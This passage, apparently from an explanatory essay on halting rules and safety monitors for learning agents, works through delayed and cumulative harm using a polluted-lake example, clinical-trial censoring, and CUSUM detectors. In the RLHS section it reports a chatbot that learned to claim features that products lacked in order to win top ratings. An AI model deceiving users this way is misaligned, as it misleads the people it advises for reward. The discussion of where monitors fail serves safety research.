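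The paper's main theorem shows that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best policy enters the danger zone with probability at most $\epsilon$, then training with a fear penalty of weight $\lambda$ loses at most $\lambda\epsilon$ in average reward. There is no corresponding limit on the number of catastrophes. In the Atari game Seaquest, agents with the fear model scored higher than agents without it but died about as often.

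The method needs only someone who can recognise a catastrophe after it has happened, which the judge at the lake can do. But with a radius of 20, it would fail there. The first fish die at step 71, so the program would label the 20 steps before that as dangerous and everything earlier as safe. The fear model would then learn that the 21st discharge, the commitment point, is safe. Labelling that point correctly would require a radius of at least 50, and the designer would have to know the delay already to choose it.

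### Looking ahead

Thomas and colleagues trained an agent that learns a model of how the world responds to its actions and practises on short imagined continuations of real situations. If a continuation ends in an unsafe state, the agent receives a penalty $C$ at that step and every later one. Their theory assumes that every irrecoverable state leads to an unsafe one within a fixed number of steps, $H^*$. For a car, $H^*$ is about the time it takes to brake to a standstill.

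Given this number, they worked out how large the penalty must be. If the reward per step lies between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, the best policy never takes an unsafe action from a safe state as long as

$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max}.$$

The factor $\gamma^{H^*}$ appears because the agent discounts a penalty that comes $H^*$ steps later. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, a penalty of 0.11 per step is enough for $H^* = 10$. The required penalty rises to 0.66 for the lake's 50-step delay, about 150 for 500 steps, and about 23,000 for 1,000 steps. A designer who underestimates the delay will set the penalty too low, and the agent may then get a higher discounted return by causing the harm.

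With a learned model, the guarantee also requires that the model predict a set of possible next states that always includes the true one, and that some action still look good enough under the worst of these predictions. The implemented algorithm drops the worst-case requirement and averages over several models instead, because assuming the worst case made the agent too cautious to explore. In tests on four simulated robots, it looked 10 steps ahead and caused far fewer violations than several methods without a model, with comparable reward. The model should predict more than $H^*$ steps ahead, but $H^*$ isn't known in advance, and errors grow with each step because every prediction feeds into the next.

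### Handing over to a backup

A supervisor can also compare the agent's proposed action with what a trusted backup would do. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, call their version SAILR. It needs a backup policy $\mu$, such as a cautious controller, and an estimate $\bar Q(s,a)$ of the risk of reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes action $a$ now and the backup takes over from then on. The backup steps in when the proposed action adds more than a small amount $\eta$ to the risk:

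$$\bar Q(s,a) - \bar Q(s,\mu) > \eta$$

During training, the agent experiences each intervention as the end of the episode, with a reward of $-1$. After training, it runs without the supervisor.

While the supervisor is active, the probability of reaching an unsafe state, with later steps discounted, is at most

$$\bar Q(d_0,\mu) + \frac{\min(\sigma+\eta,\ 2\gamma)}{1-\gamma}.$$

The first term is the estimated risk of using the backup from the start. The number $\sigma$ measures how far the estimates can understate the risk from one step to the next. After training, the bound rises by the amount the agent's policy falls short of the best policy for the altered training problem. The guarantee requires the backup to be safe only from the starting position, but it is sensitive to errors in $\bar Q$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a combined $\sigma + \eta$ of 0.001 adds 10 percentage points to the permitted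 risk. A $\bar Q$ learned from runs too short to show the harm would have a large $\sigma$, so the bound would guarantee very little.

Oddly, the method also stops intervening once the backup can no longer keep the agent safe. No action is then riskier than the backup's, so the difference is zero. Wagener and colleagues intended this, because it lets the agent go on exploring. In the lake example, if one miscalculation let the 21st discharge through, the supervisor would not block any of the next 50. The calculation treats dead fish as a single event that either happens or doesn't, so 355 units count as no worse than 105.

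### Safety filters

A *safety filter* checks every action an agent proposes and replaces any that would lead out of the safe set. Unlike the supervisor in SAILR, it usually stays in place after training. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three families of filters that rely on a backup controller.

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, study a *perfect* filter, which lets every safe action through unchanged and replaces every other action with a safe one. They proved that an agent that starts inside $\Omega^*$ and acts through such a filter never leaves $\Omega^*$, whatever actions it tries while learning. They also proved that learning algorithms that converge without the filter converge with it, and that the best policy learned through the filter gets as much reward as the best policy that is never unsafe. The theorem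 assumes that the perfect filter exists and that the rules of the environment don't change over time, but it doesn't show how to build the filter.

For their experiments the team built two approximations and tested them on a simulated car that must avoid walls and pillars:

- The *value-based* filter uses a learned estimate of how safe the current state is. It let some violations through because the estimate was imperfect.
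- The *rollout-based* filter simulates the proposed action followed by a learned emergency manoeuvre. It allows the action only if the car reaches a state known to be safe within a fixed number of steps. It had no violations in any of five training runs on either task.

One comparison agent had no filter and was trained under a plain halting rule, with each episode ending immediately after a violation. It had more violations during training than either filtered agent on both tasks, and its final reward was no higher. So even when harm was immediately visible, the agent under the halting rule had to crash before it could learn, while the agent with the better filter did not.

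The rollout-based filter has a perfect record because a stationary car is safe in this simulation, and the filter only has to check that the car can stop in time. The plant is just as easy to stop, but after the 21st discharge the fish die even if it stops. If a designer copied the car's test and treated "plant stopped" as a safe state, the filter would approve every discharge.

### Does a learned safety value solve the problem of delay?

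A perfect safety value would mark the 21st discharge into the lake as unsafe before the plant made it, so the 50 steps before the fish die would no longer matter. Methods that learn such values have also become less dependent on guessing the delay. In *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) object to the fixed horizon that Thomas and colleagues use. Their own penalty for entering an unsafe state at step $t$ grows as $1/\gamma^t$, which cancels the discounting. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a fixed penalty of 100 at step 200 counts for only about 13 at the start of the episode, while theirs counts for 100 whenever it comes. In theory, safe states then have positive values and irrecoverable ones have negative values, so a filter only has to check the sign.

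Sue and colleagues prove that their filter keeps the agent safe if the learned values are exactly right. In practice they aren't, so the team raised the threshold above zero until the filter was cautious enough. In a simulated driving task, this gave no violations in 100 test episodes. But a higher threshold only corrects for errors in values that are roughly right, not for a kind of harm that never appeared in training. The method also limits the length of each training episode. If we applied it to the lake in 60-step episodes, each starting with a clean lake, no fish would die during training. At 5 units per step, the states from step 21 to step 60 would all be irrecoverable, but they would all appear safe in the data.

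The values have to come from somewhere, and there are two sources: a model that covers the whole delay, or observed failures. Take the model first, and suppose a filter at the outlet simulates $h$ steps ahead with perfect accuracy, assuming no further discharge after the one proposed. At 5 units per step and with $h$ no greater than 50, the filter raises its first objection when the plant has released

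$$100 + 5\,(50 - h) \text{ units.}$$

A filter that looks 20 steps ahead reduces the total from about 350 units to 250, still far above the limit. Only a filter that looks the full 50 steps ahead stops the plant at 100. A shorter lookahead reduces committed harm in proportion to its length, but does not prevent the deaths.

Learning from failures instead means living through them. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, studied an agent that receives a damage signal and marks an action as unsafe once it has seen damage follow. It also marks any action that leads to a state in which every option is already marked, so the marks spread backwards from the damage towards the commitment point. They define the *lag* $L$ as the longest wait before the potential damage from an unsafe action shows, and prove that the expected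 number of trials needed to find every unsafe action is at most

$$(L+1)\,\frac{N}{\mu}\left(1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1N\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of combinations of state and action and $\mu$ is the smallest probability of any transition that can happen at all. With a lag of 50 the limit is 51 times what it would be with no lag. Castellano and colleagues call their bound loose, so the real number may be much lower.

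Because learned values spread backward, they have one advantage over a fixed radius. The agent can piece together the sequence from discharge to dead fish from separate steps, without seeing all of it in a single run, provided that each state records the waste still on its way. This condition is hard to meet at the lake, because a full description has to include the amount of waste at each of the 50 stages between the plant and the shore. If each amount is a whole number of units from 0 to 5, there are $6^{50}$ (about $10^{39}$) possible combinations, far too many to try one by one. A designer who knows that only the total matters can replace the 50 amounts with a single number, but that again requires knowing how the harm arises.

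A learned safety value can therefore trigger a stop at the commitment point, before the damage is visible, but only for harm whose development somebody has modelled or watched to the end. The experiments above all come from games and simulated or laboratory machines. In most of them, a mistake shows within seconds and researchers can easily repeat it thousands of times. They are good evidence for cars and walking robots but weak evidence for slow harm that nobody has seen before. Later guards built on language models are meant to overcome this limit by forecasting harm from general knowledge, without a record of similar failures.

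## Harm that appears after the episode has ended

An episode can end before anyone can see the full harm. Suppose the plant's episodes last 60 steps instead of 200, the lake starts clean, and the plant discharges 5 units per step, for a total of 300. When the episode ends, only the first ten discharges have reached the shore. These total 50 units, half of what the fish can tolerate, so the judge sees live fish and never halts the plant. The other 250 units arrive over the next 50 steps and bring the total at the shore to three times what the fish can tolerate.

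If the next episode begins immediately, the first fish die at its 11th step and the judge halts it. All the waste that killed them came from the first episode, so the judge would have halted the second at the same step even if the plant had discharged nothing during it. Anyone who trains the agent on these two episodes is therefore using swapped labels, with the first episode marked safe and the second marked harmful.

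Longer episodes make such cases rarer, but anything the plant discharges in the last 50 steps still reaches the shore too late for the judge to see. At a steady 0.6 units per step, a 200-step episode ends with 90 units at the shore and 30 on the way, and the fish die 17 steps after it ends. An agent that released 100 units in the first 150 steps and then ran at full power could release 350 units without a halt.

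### What the observation window misses

Statisticians call it *censoring* when observation ends before an outcome has had time to appear. Harm may still emerge after an episode that ended without visible damage, so an operator who records the episode as safe is guessing.

The size of the error depends on the delay. Let $F(t)$ be the share of harmful episodes in which damage is visible by time $t$, and let $W$ be the length of the observation window, with both times counted from the same moment. The judge sees a share $F(W)$ of the harmful episodes, and the operator records the remaining $1 - F(W)$ as safe. If a share $p$ of all episodes is harmful, the apparent share is

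$$p \cdot F(W).$$

In the 60-step lake episodes, the first damage comes 71 steps after the start, so $F(60) = 0$ and the judge misses all of it. More often the delay varies. Suppose it follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 100 steps from the start of the episode, which means that hidden damage has the same chance of surfacing at every step. With a 60-step window,

$$F(60) = 1 - e^{-60/100} \approx 0.45.$$

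If 10% of episodes are harmful, the judge detects harm in 4.5% of them. An operator who has promised to withdraw the agent once the rate passes 5% will keep it running. More episodes won't correct the mistake, because they only make the estimate of 4.5% more precise.

| Window | Harmful episodes seen | Apparent rate (true rate 10%) | Chance that an episode without visible damage is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
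| 60 steps | 45% | 4.5% | 5.7% |
| 100 steps | 63% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| 200 steps | 86% | 8.6% | 1.5% |
| 300 steps | 95% | 9.5% | 0.6% |

The last column is $p\,(1-F(W))\,/\,(1-p\,F(W))$, the share of harmful episodes among those that showed no damage. At 60 steps, seeing no damage lowers the estimated risk only from 10% to 5.7%.

An operator who knows $F$ can reverse the calculation by dividing 4.5% by 0.45. People working in cancer medicine and online advertising, who have to make decisions before all their outcomes are known, do something similar.

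### Patients whose outcome is still pending

A phase I cancer trial gives small groups of patients rising doses of a treatment to find the highest dose with an acceptable risk of severe side effects, usually 20 to 30%. Researchers have traditionally counted only side effects from the first cycle of treatment, which lasts about 28 days. That was reasonable for older chemotherapy drugs, which tend to cause harm early, but newer treatments can cause harm later. *Design considerations for early-phase clinical trials of immune-oncology agents* cites data on 576 melanoma patients who took the immunotherapy drug nivolumab. Their median onset of side effects ranged from 5.0 weeks for the skin to 15.1 weeks for the kidneys, so a 28-day window would miss at least half of the side effects in either organ. *Dose finding studies for therapies with late‐onset toxicities* (Barnett, Boix and colleagues,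 2022) cites a review which found that, across 36 phase I trials, 57% of severe side effects came after the first cycle.

Waiting for every patient to complete a long observation window before treating the next can make a trial impractically slow. Counting patients still under observation as safe underestimates the risk, but leaving them out overestimates it. This is because patients who have a side effect count as soon as it appears, while those without one count only after the whole window has passed.

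Cheung and Chappell (2000), in *Sequential designs for phase I clinical trials with late-onset toxicities*, proposed a middle way, the *time-to-event continual reassessment method* (TITE-CRM). It counts unfinished patients in part. van Werkhoven, Hinsley and colleagues (2020), in *Practicalities in running early-phase trials*, set out the calculation. Let $T$ be the length of the window and $t_j$ the time for which the researchers have followed patient $j$. Write $y_j = 1$ if the patient has had a severe side effect and $y_j = 0$ if not. The usual weight is

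$$w_j = \begin{cases} t_j/T & \text{if } y_j = 0 \\ 1 & \text{if } y_j = 1. \end{cases}$$

A curve $p(x,\beta)$ gives the risk at dose $x$, and the data determine its parameter $\beta$ through the likelihood

$$L(\beta) = \prod_j \big[w_j\, p(x_j,\beta)\big]^{y_j}\,\big[1 - w_j\, p(x_j,\beta)\big]^{1-y_j}.$$

The second bracket is the window formula again. If side effects are equally likely to appear at any time during a window of length $T$, the share visible by time $t$ is $F(t) = t/T$, and the probability of having seen none by then is $1 - p\,t/T$.

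Take four invented patients on the same dose, with a 24-week window:

| Patient | Follow-up | Severe side effect | Weight | Factor in the likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 weeks | No | 1 | $1-p$ |
| B | 12 weeks | No | 0.5 | $1-0.5p$ |
| C | 18 weeks | Yes, in week 18 | 1 | $p$ |
| D | 6 weeks | No | 0.25 | $1-0.25p$ |

The product of the four factors is largest at $p \approx 0.39$. Counting B and D as safe would give 25%, and leaving them out would give 50%. If the acceptable risk is 30%, the first of these shortcuts would make the dose look fine, while the weighted estimate puts it above the limit. (A real trial also uses prior estimates and the results at other doses, so it would not depend on four people.)

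The weights are reliable only if the assumption about timing is right. If this treatment never causes side effects before week 12, the follow-up of B and D contains no information, and the right estimate is 50% after all. Researchers can change the weights when they know something about when side effects occur. In a lung cancer trial of the drug olaparib, van Werkhoven and colleagues describe a one-year window in which the first three months carried half the weight, because the team expected early and late side effects to be about equally common.

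*Handling Incomplete or Late-Onset Toxicities in Early-Phase Dose-Finding Clinical Trials* (Yin, Mander and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 61 trials that used the method or a close variant. In 54% of them, the researchers assumed that side effects were equally likely at any time in the window. There were too few side effects to check this assumption, and 57% of the trials did not report when the side effects occurred.

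Trials can finish much sooner if they don't wait for full follow-up at each step. In Cheung and Chappell's simulations, a trial that would have taken up to 12 years took 2 to 4. Yin and colleagues calculated that a pancreatic cancer trial that took 75 weeks would have taken 162 with full follow-up at each step.

*Practical modifications to the time-to-event continual reassessment method* (Polley, 2011) reports that the method raises doses too aggressively when patients join quickly and side effects come late. Many patients then have small weights, but together they can make a dose look safe before anyone has been on it for long. Researchers therefore add rules that do not depend on the weights. In CHARIOT, a British trial for cancer of the oesophagus with a 24-week window, the first three patients must complete treatment and follow-up before anyone may receive a higher dose. In the olaparib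 trial, at least three patients had to spend three months on a dose before it could be raised.

Even with such rules, the errors can be large. Barnett and colleagues simulated trials of up to 30 patients under eight designs with standard stopping rules. A modified version of TITE-CRM, among the most promising designs overall, stopped only about 72% of trials for safety when every dose was too dangerous, and it wrongly stopped half of the trials when the lowest dose was acceptable.

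### "Not yet" instead of "no"

Advertisers want to know which clicks lead to a purchase, called a *conversion*. Chapelle (2014) noted in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* that a conversion can come up to a month after a person sees the advertisement. A program trained on yesterday's data would count many future buyers as non-buyers.

Chapelle trained two models together. The first estimates the probability that a person will ever buy, and the second estimates how long a buyer takes, assuming delays are exponential. A missing purchase counts as a "no" if the time since the advertisement is long compared with the predicted delay. If the time is short, the missing purchase provides almost no information, and the program in effect leaves the case out. The likelihood of seeing no purchase by time $t$ is again $1 - p\,F(t)$, as in the cancer trials, except that the program learns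 $F$ from the data instead of assuming it.

Assuming the wrong distribution for the delay can make the estimate inaccurate. *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction* (2018) dropped the exponential assumption, estimated the distribution's shape from the data, and predicted conversions better on a real dataset. Badanidiyuru Varadaraja, Evdokimov and colleagues (2021), in *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback*, report that delays differ between advertisers, are sometimes very long, and can change over time.

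Both fields therefore depend on two things that an operator of a new agent may not have. The first is a set of cases that somebody has followed to the end. Without them, a true rate of 10% with long delays and a true rate of 4.5% with short delays can produce the same number of cases within the window. The timing of the visible cases helps tell the two apart, but only if later delays follow the same pattern as early ones. Harm that never appears before step 1,000 leaves no trace in a 60-step window, so there is nothing to correct.

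The other requirement is a stable delay distribution. Cases followed for a year show what the delays were a year ago. A drug stays the same during a trial, but training keeps changing the agent's policy, and the new policy may cause different kinds of harm with different delays. If the training signal comes from halts, training discourages only harm that appears soon enough to trigger a halt, so slower kinds may make up a growing share of the harm that remains.

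### Ratings before and after the consequences

Another way to deal with a pending outcome is to simulate it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried this with chatbots that give advice in *RLHS* (Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation). Developers commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and the chatbot learns to produce the kind they prefer. People usually give this feedback at the end of the conversation, so if the chatbot has recommended a television, they rate the advice before seeing the television.

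Liang and colleagues built three tasks: shopping, choosing a restaurant and choosing an online course. In each case there were three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot could see the full list, while the customer had to ask. The team scored the result by what the customer ended up with:

- 0 for choosing nothing
- −1 for an option that did not meet the customer's requirement
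- otherwise, the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid

A larger language model played the customers and supplied about 11,000 comparisons per task. In one condition, it judged the conversation as soon as it ended. In the other, it first received some information about how the choice turned out, such as whether the television had the resolution the customer wanted.

With immediate feedback, one of the chatbots in the shopping task learned to claim features that the products lacked. It earned mostly top ratings, but its customers' average score fell to −0.71. When feedback came after the simulated outcome, their average score was +0.18.

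The team then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people, who rated the advice from 1 to 5 after deciding and again after the team told buyers whether the product met their requirement.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score of the choice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
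| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row matters most for a halting rule because people rated both chatbots almost equally at the end of the conversation, so a judge deciding then could not have told the good adviser from the bad one. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, people's early ratings had no detectable relation to how well they had chosen.

The simulation works because the chatbot's answer affects it only through the customer's choice. Overstating a product's quality raises the customer's hopes but cannot give the product a feature it lacks, so the chatbot no longer benefits from exaggerating. The simulator can be fairly crude. When the team used the small chatbot's own model to simulate outcomes, the score dropped only from 0.18 to 0.12.

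Liang and colleagues also derived a limit on how far a comparison of two policies can be off if the evaluator sees only $N$ steps of consequences. With rewards between $\underline r$ and $\bar r$, the error is at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}\,(\bar r - \underline r)}{1-\gamma}.$$

For rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the largest possible total is 100. The error can be as much as 60 with 50 steps of hindsight but only about 0.65 with 500. This limit on the error shrinks because discounting makes late consequences count for less, so it gives no assurance to anyone who thinks a disaster at step 1,000 matters as much as one today.

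A simulated outcome can also reflect only the information the simulator has. Anyone can look up a television's resolution, and a customer finds out soon after delivery. But a simulator that left out the lake's current would show live fish at the far shore however much waste the plant discharged. Liang and colleagues accept that a simple query may not be enough for processes with many stages and long chains of cause and effect. Their results are good evidence that the timing of feedback matters, but weaker evidence that simulation can replace waiting when nobody yet understands the harm.

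### Effects that outlast the agent

Software agents write files, change settings and create instructions for other programs, and all of these stay in place when the agent is halted. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentLoupe* that an unrelated program may act on such a file hours or days after the agent has exited. A monitor that follows only the agent's own processes may miss this later event, and even if another monitor sees it, the event may look like ordinary activity unrelated to the agent.

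In that case a longer observation window is not enough, because somebody must also connect the late harm to the right episode. Bao and colleagues propose labelling whatever the agent touches, so that later events can be traced to the request that started them. The method worked in two case studies, but they have not yet measured how often the labels miss a connection or suggest a false one.

### Watching for longer

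When the delay is short and known, the right answer is to keep watching after the episode ends. After a 60-step episode at the lake, the last waste reaches the shore at step 110, so the judge needs to watch for 50 more steps. That nearly doubles the time per episode, which many operators could accept.

The longer harm takes to appear, the fewer episodes an operator can run if they wait to assess each one before starting the next. With the exponential delays used earlier, it takes 300 steps to observe 95% of the harm, which is five times the length of the episode. An operator who waits that long each time can therefore run only a fifth as many episodes as one who doesn't wait.

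An operator who does not wait takes a different risk. Suppose harm always shows exactly 300 steps after an episode starts, and 1,000 copies of the agent run 60-step episodes one after another. By the time the first harm is visible, they have completed 5,000 episodes. If 10% of episodes are harmful, about 500 of these were. Committed harm across a fleet is roughly the rate of harm multiplied by the delay, as it is within a single episode.

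Clinical researchers have developed compromises that an operator could copy. *Monitoring late-onset toxicities in phase I trials using predicted risks* (Bekele, Ji and colleagues, 2008) describes a method that pauses recruitment whenever the predicted risk to future patients becomes too high and resumes it if further follow-up lowers the risk. In simulations, this method was safer than TITE-CRM, especially when patients joined quickly, but the trials took longer on average.

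A cap on pending episodes is simpler. If no more than 20 episodes may be pending at once, and everything stops at the first visible harm, at most 20 harmful episodes can have run by then. To apply this rule, the operator needs to know the longest possible delay, but not how the delays are distributed.

Van Werkhoven and colleagues describe a test for whether a pause is worthwhile, which compares the decision if all pending cases turn out badly with the decision if none do. If the decision is the same either way, waiting gains nothing. Suppose an operator has run 100 episodes with a 5% limit on the harm rate, and 20 are still pending. With two visible harms, the final rate could be anywhere from 2% to 22%, so it makes sense to wait. With seven, the rate is already over the limit, so the operator should stop at once.

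These rules protect later episodes but do not undo the harm in the episode that reveals the problem. That protection is valuable when each harm is small and the agent will run many times, but not when the first harm is a catastrophe.

Someone also has to decide how long to keep observing after the episode ends. In the lake example, 50 extra steps are enough because we know how fast the waste travels. A judge who didn't know this might observe for only ten extra steps, see live fish at step 70 and stop, missing the first death at step 71.

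## Cumulative harm from steps that are each harmless

Watching for longer helps only if a single episode does enough harm for the judge to see. A plant that discharges 0.4 units per step releases 80 units in a 200-step episode. If the lake was clean at the start, the fish survive this episode, however long the judge keeps watching, but a second identical episode kills them.

*Cumulative harm* is harm that many actions cause together, although none of them would cause noticeable harm alone. It takes four forms. Harm can grow gradually as something accumulates, with each addition making things slightly worse. *Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011) describes factories whose smoke gradually darkens the sky. Harm can also occur only once the total crosses a threshold. In Kagan's fishing village, the fish population replenishes itself until the villagers take one fish too many, and then it crashes.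 Harm can add up across episodes, because the effects of earlier runs persist, or across agents, when each agent stays within a limit but their combined total exceeds it.

The lake example combines all four. Waste accumulates, the fish die once it reaches a threshold, each episode starts with the waste left by the previous one, and a second plant on the shore would add its own waste.

### Is each step really harmless?

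Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, argued against the view that an act's effects on others cannot make it wrong if nobody can perceive them. In his Bad Old Days case, each of a thousand torturers has one victim, already in mild pain, and turns a switch a thousand times. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but after a thousand the pain is severe. In his Harmless Torturers case, each torturer instead presses a button that turns every victim's switch once. The victims suffer as much as before, yet no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

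Are they harmless? The argument that they are has three premises. (Parfit sets it out for thirst and tiny amounts of water, but it works the same way here.)

1. The victim could not notice the difference that any single turn makes.
2. Pain cannot get worse by an amount that the victim could not possibly notice.
3. If the pain after one turn is no worse than before it, and the pain after two turns is no worse than after one, then the pain after two turns is no worse than at the start.

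Applying the third premise a thousand times implies that the victim ends up no worse off than at the start, which is absurd. The first premise is part of the story, so the second or third must be false. Parfit rejects the second because he thinks someone can mind a pain slightly more without noticing, just as people make small mistakes when they report other experiences. Anyone who keeps the second premise must reject the third and accept that acts can do harm together although none does any harm alone. Parfit argues that the torturers act wrongly whichever premise is false.

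Each answer implies a different fault in a judge who examines one step at a time. If the second premise is false, every step does a little harm that the judge's senses are too coarse to register. If the third is false, the judge may be right about every step and still go wrong by adding the verdicts together, so a thousand correct verdicts of "no noticeable change" don't show that the run was harmless. The fault is easier to identify at the lake than with pain, because waste is a physical quantity and a gauge could register 0.4 units even though the fish look the same.

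In Parfit's Single Torturer case, natural causes have already brought the victims to the pain of 500 turns, and one man alone adds one turn to each machine. Parfit was inclined to call this wrong but knew many people who disagreed, so he preferred to explain the wrongness of the thousand torturers by what they do as a group. In a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), he withdrew that explanation and wrote that we never need to appeal to what groups do together. Blame is hard to assign in such cases, but people can apply a halting rule without assigning it. If earlier episodes have put 99 units into the lake, the next few units matter regardless of who released the rest.

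Warren Quinn's essay *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (2012), first published in 1990, makes torturer and victim the same person. A man wears a medical device with settings from 0 (off) to 1,000, and the steps between settings are too small to feel. Each week he may experiment with the settings and then move up by one, for which he receives $10,000. Two premises seem hard to deny:

- He feels no difference between neighbouring settings and wants the money, so he prefers every setting to the one below it.
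- He can easily feel the difference between settings that are far apart, and at 1,000 he would give back all $10 million to be at 0 again.

Together these premises make his preferences circular. The chapter *The Self-Torturer*, in the book *Paradox Lost*, rejects the first premise, arguing that an increase in pain too small to detect can still be real and can outweigh a benefit that the man does detect. Quinn advised choosing an acceptable stopping point in advance and keeping to it, but when the man reaches that point, he will still prefer one more step to stopping.

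The plant is in a similar position. Each discharge visibly increases output and causes no visible loss, so an agent that weighs one step at a time always has a reason to continue. Quinn's stopping point is in effect a budget, and it works only if something holds the agent to it.

### Kagan's reply that some step must make a difference

Kagan denies that a chain of imperceptible steps can lead from no pain to agony. He imagines a victim connected to a machine with a thousand switches. When asked whether he is in pain, the victim answers "no" with no switches on and "yes" with all of them on. If every state felt exactly like the one before it, he would still answer "no" at the end. So his answer must change at some point, and since it is a direct report of how he feels, the state where it changes must feel different from the one before it.

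The change may be very small. Kagan suggests that the victim might report mild discomfort 11 times out of 100 instead of 10. A judge would need to ask the victim nearly 15,000 times in each state to have an 80% chance of telling those rates apart, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm.

Comparing adjacent states may be the wrong test. Kagan writes that states 66 and 67 might seem identical side by side, while 66 feels like state 0 and 67 does not. A judge should therefore compare each observation with a fixed baseline, ideally from before the first episode, rather than with the previous step. This helps where visible damage grows with the stock, as with a darkening sky, but not with the lake, where the fish look equally alive at 0 units and at 100.

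Kagan has a different argument for cases with thresholds. Suppose a butcher orders 25 more chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most purchases change nothing, but each has a 1 in 25 chance of causing the suffering of 25 birds, so the expected harm of each is one bird's suffering. In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, Nefsky doubts that, for many products, one purchase more or less makes a difference.

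Kagan adds a refinement that makes it harder to find a guilty step. If customers buy exactly 25 chickens, each of them could have prevented the order by staying away, but if they buy 67, none of them could. Likewise, if the plant makes exactly 251 discharges of 0.4 units, the lake receives 100.4, and leaving out any one of them would have saved the fish. If it makes 252, the fish would have died anyway with any one left out. In each case, asking whether the fish would have lived without a given discharge gets the same answer for every discharge, so the question can't single one out.

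Expected harm is a better measure, but a halting rule that considers each step separately can easily miss the cumulative risk. Suppose the judge knows only that the fish will die at some total between 0 and 200 units, with every value equally likely. Each of the first 250 discharges then carries a risk below 0.5%. A rule that halts when a single step's risk reaches 1% allows all of them, although together they have a 50% chance of killing the fish. Kagan's argument supports counting every step's share of the expected harm, not waiting for a step that is dangerous by itself.

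### Detectors that add up

A threshold on single steps never fires if all the steps are small. The *cumulative-sum test*, a standard tool of industrial quality control, instead keeps a score $S$ and updates it with each new reading $x_t$:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - k), \qquad \text{halt when } S_t \ge h.$$

The allowance $k$ is the amount per step that the designer regards as normal. Each step adds the discharge minus $k$ to the score, but the score never falls below zero, so the agent builds up no credit during a long quiet stretch. With $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$, a steady discharge of 0.7 units raises the score by 0.2 per step, and the rule halts the plant after 25 steps. A steady discharge of 0.4 units is below $k$, so it never raises the score.

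Suppose somebody installs an accurate gauge at the outlet, and the lake starts clean. These are the points at which four rules would fire:

| Discharge | More than 1 unit in a step | Cumulative-sum test | More than 100 units in an episode | More than 100 units across episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 units every step | Never | Step 25 | Step 143 | Step 143 |
| 0.5 units every step | Never | Never | Never | Episode 2, step 1 |
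| 0.4 units every step | Never | Never | Never | Episode 2, step 51 |
| 5 units every 20 steps | Step 1 | Never | Never | Episode 3, step 1 |

The cumulative-sum test catches 0.7 units per step when the plant has released only 17.5 units, much sooner than a budget would. But it limits the rate and not the total. Since the score rises by at least $x_t - k$ at every step, $n$ steps without a halt guarantee only that

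$$x_1 + \dots + x_n < kn + h.$$

That is 105 units after 200 steps and 505 after 1,000. The test would be exactly right for a lake that cleared 0.5 units per step, because $S$ would then equal the waste still in the water. In a lake that clears nothing, the right allowance is zero, and with $k = 0$ and $h = 100$ the test is a plain running total.

Real gauges make errors, which is the usual reason for having an allowance. Let $\mu$ be the true discharge, and suppose each reading is off by a random amount with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a standard approximation for the average number of steps before a halt is

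$$N \approx \frac{e^{-2\Delta b} + 2\Delta b - 1}{2\Delta^2}, \qquad \Delta = \frac{\mu-k}{\sigma}, \quad b = \frac{h}{\sigma} + 1.166.$$

With $k = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, it gives these figures:

| Threshold $h$ | Average steps to a halt at 0.7 units | Average steps to a halt at 0.4 units | Share of 200-step episodes at 0.4 units that the rule halts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 12 | 104 | About 85% |
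| 5 | 25 | 1,020 | About 18% |
| 10 | 50 | 59,000 | About 0.3% |

Raising the threshold from 5 to 10 doubles the time it takes to detect the faster discharge and makes halts at the slower one, 0.4 units per step, nearly 60 times rarer. That trade-off is well worth making if the slower discharge is harmless, as it is in a single episode that starts with a clean lake. Over two episodes, however, the same discharge kills the fish, so the higher threshold prevents halts that would have been correct.

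A running total has the opposite weakness, because it adds up the gauge's errors along with the waste. With the same gauge, random errors alone put the total off by about 8 units after 250 readings. If a gauge always read 0.05 units too high, the total would reach the budget after 2,000 steps even with the plant switched off.

### Two episodes at 0.4 units per step

In the original lake, which has no gauge, the first episode ends with 60 units at the shore and 20 still in transit. This stays within a budget of 100 units per episode, and the judge sees live fish throughout. In the second episode, the total in the lake reaches 100 units at step 50 and exceeds it at step 51, the commitment point. The first fish die at step 101, and the judge halts the plant. Another 20 units are still in transit, so the stock at the shore eventually reaches 120.4.

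The judge halts the second episode after it has released only 40.4 units, about half as much as the first episode, which passed. If a third episode begins, the judge will see dead fish and halt the plant at the first step, whatever the agent does.

A smaller budget per episode only postpones the harm. Since the lake clears nothing, keeping 1,000 episodes within 100 units requires a budget of no more than 0.1 units per episode. The running total has to carry over from one episode to the next.

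### Budgets that the agent can see

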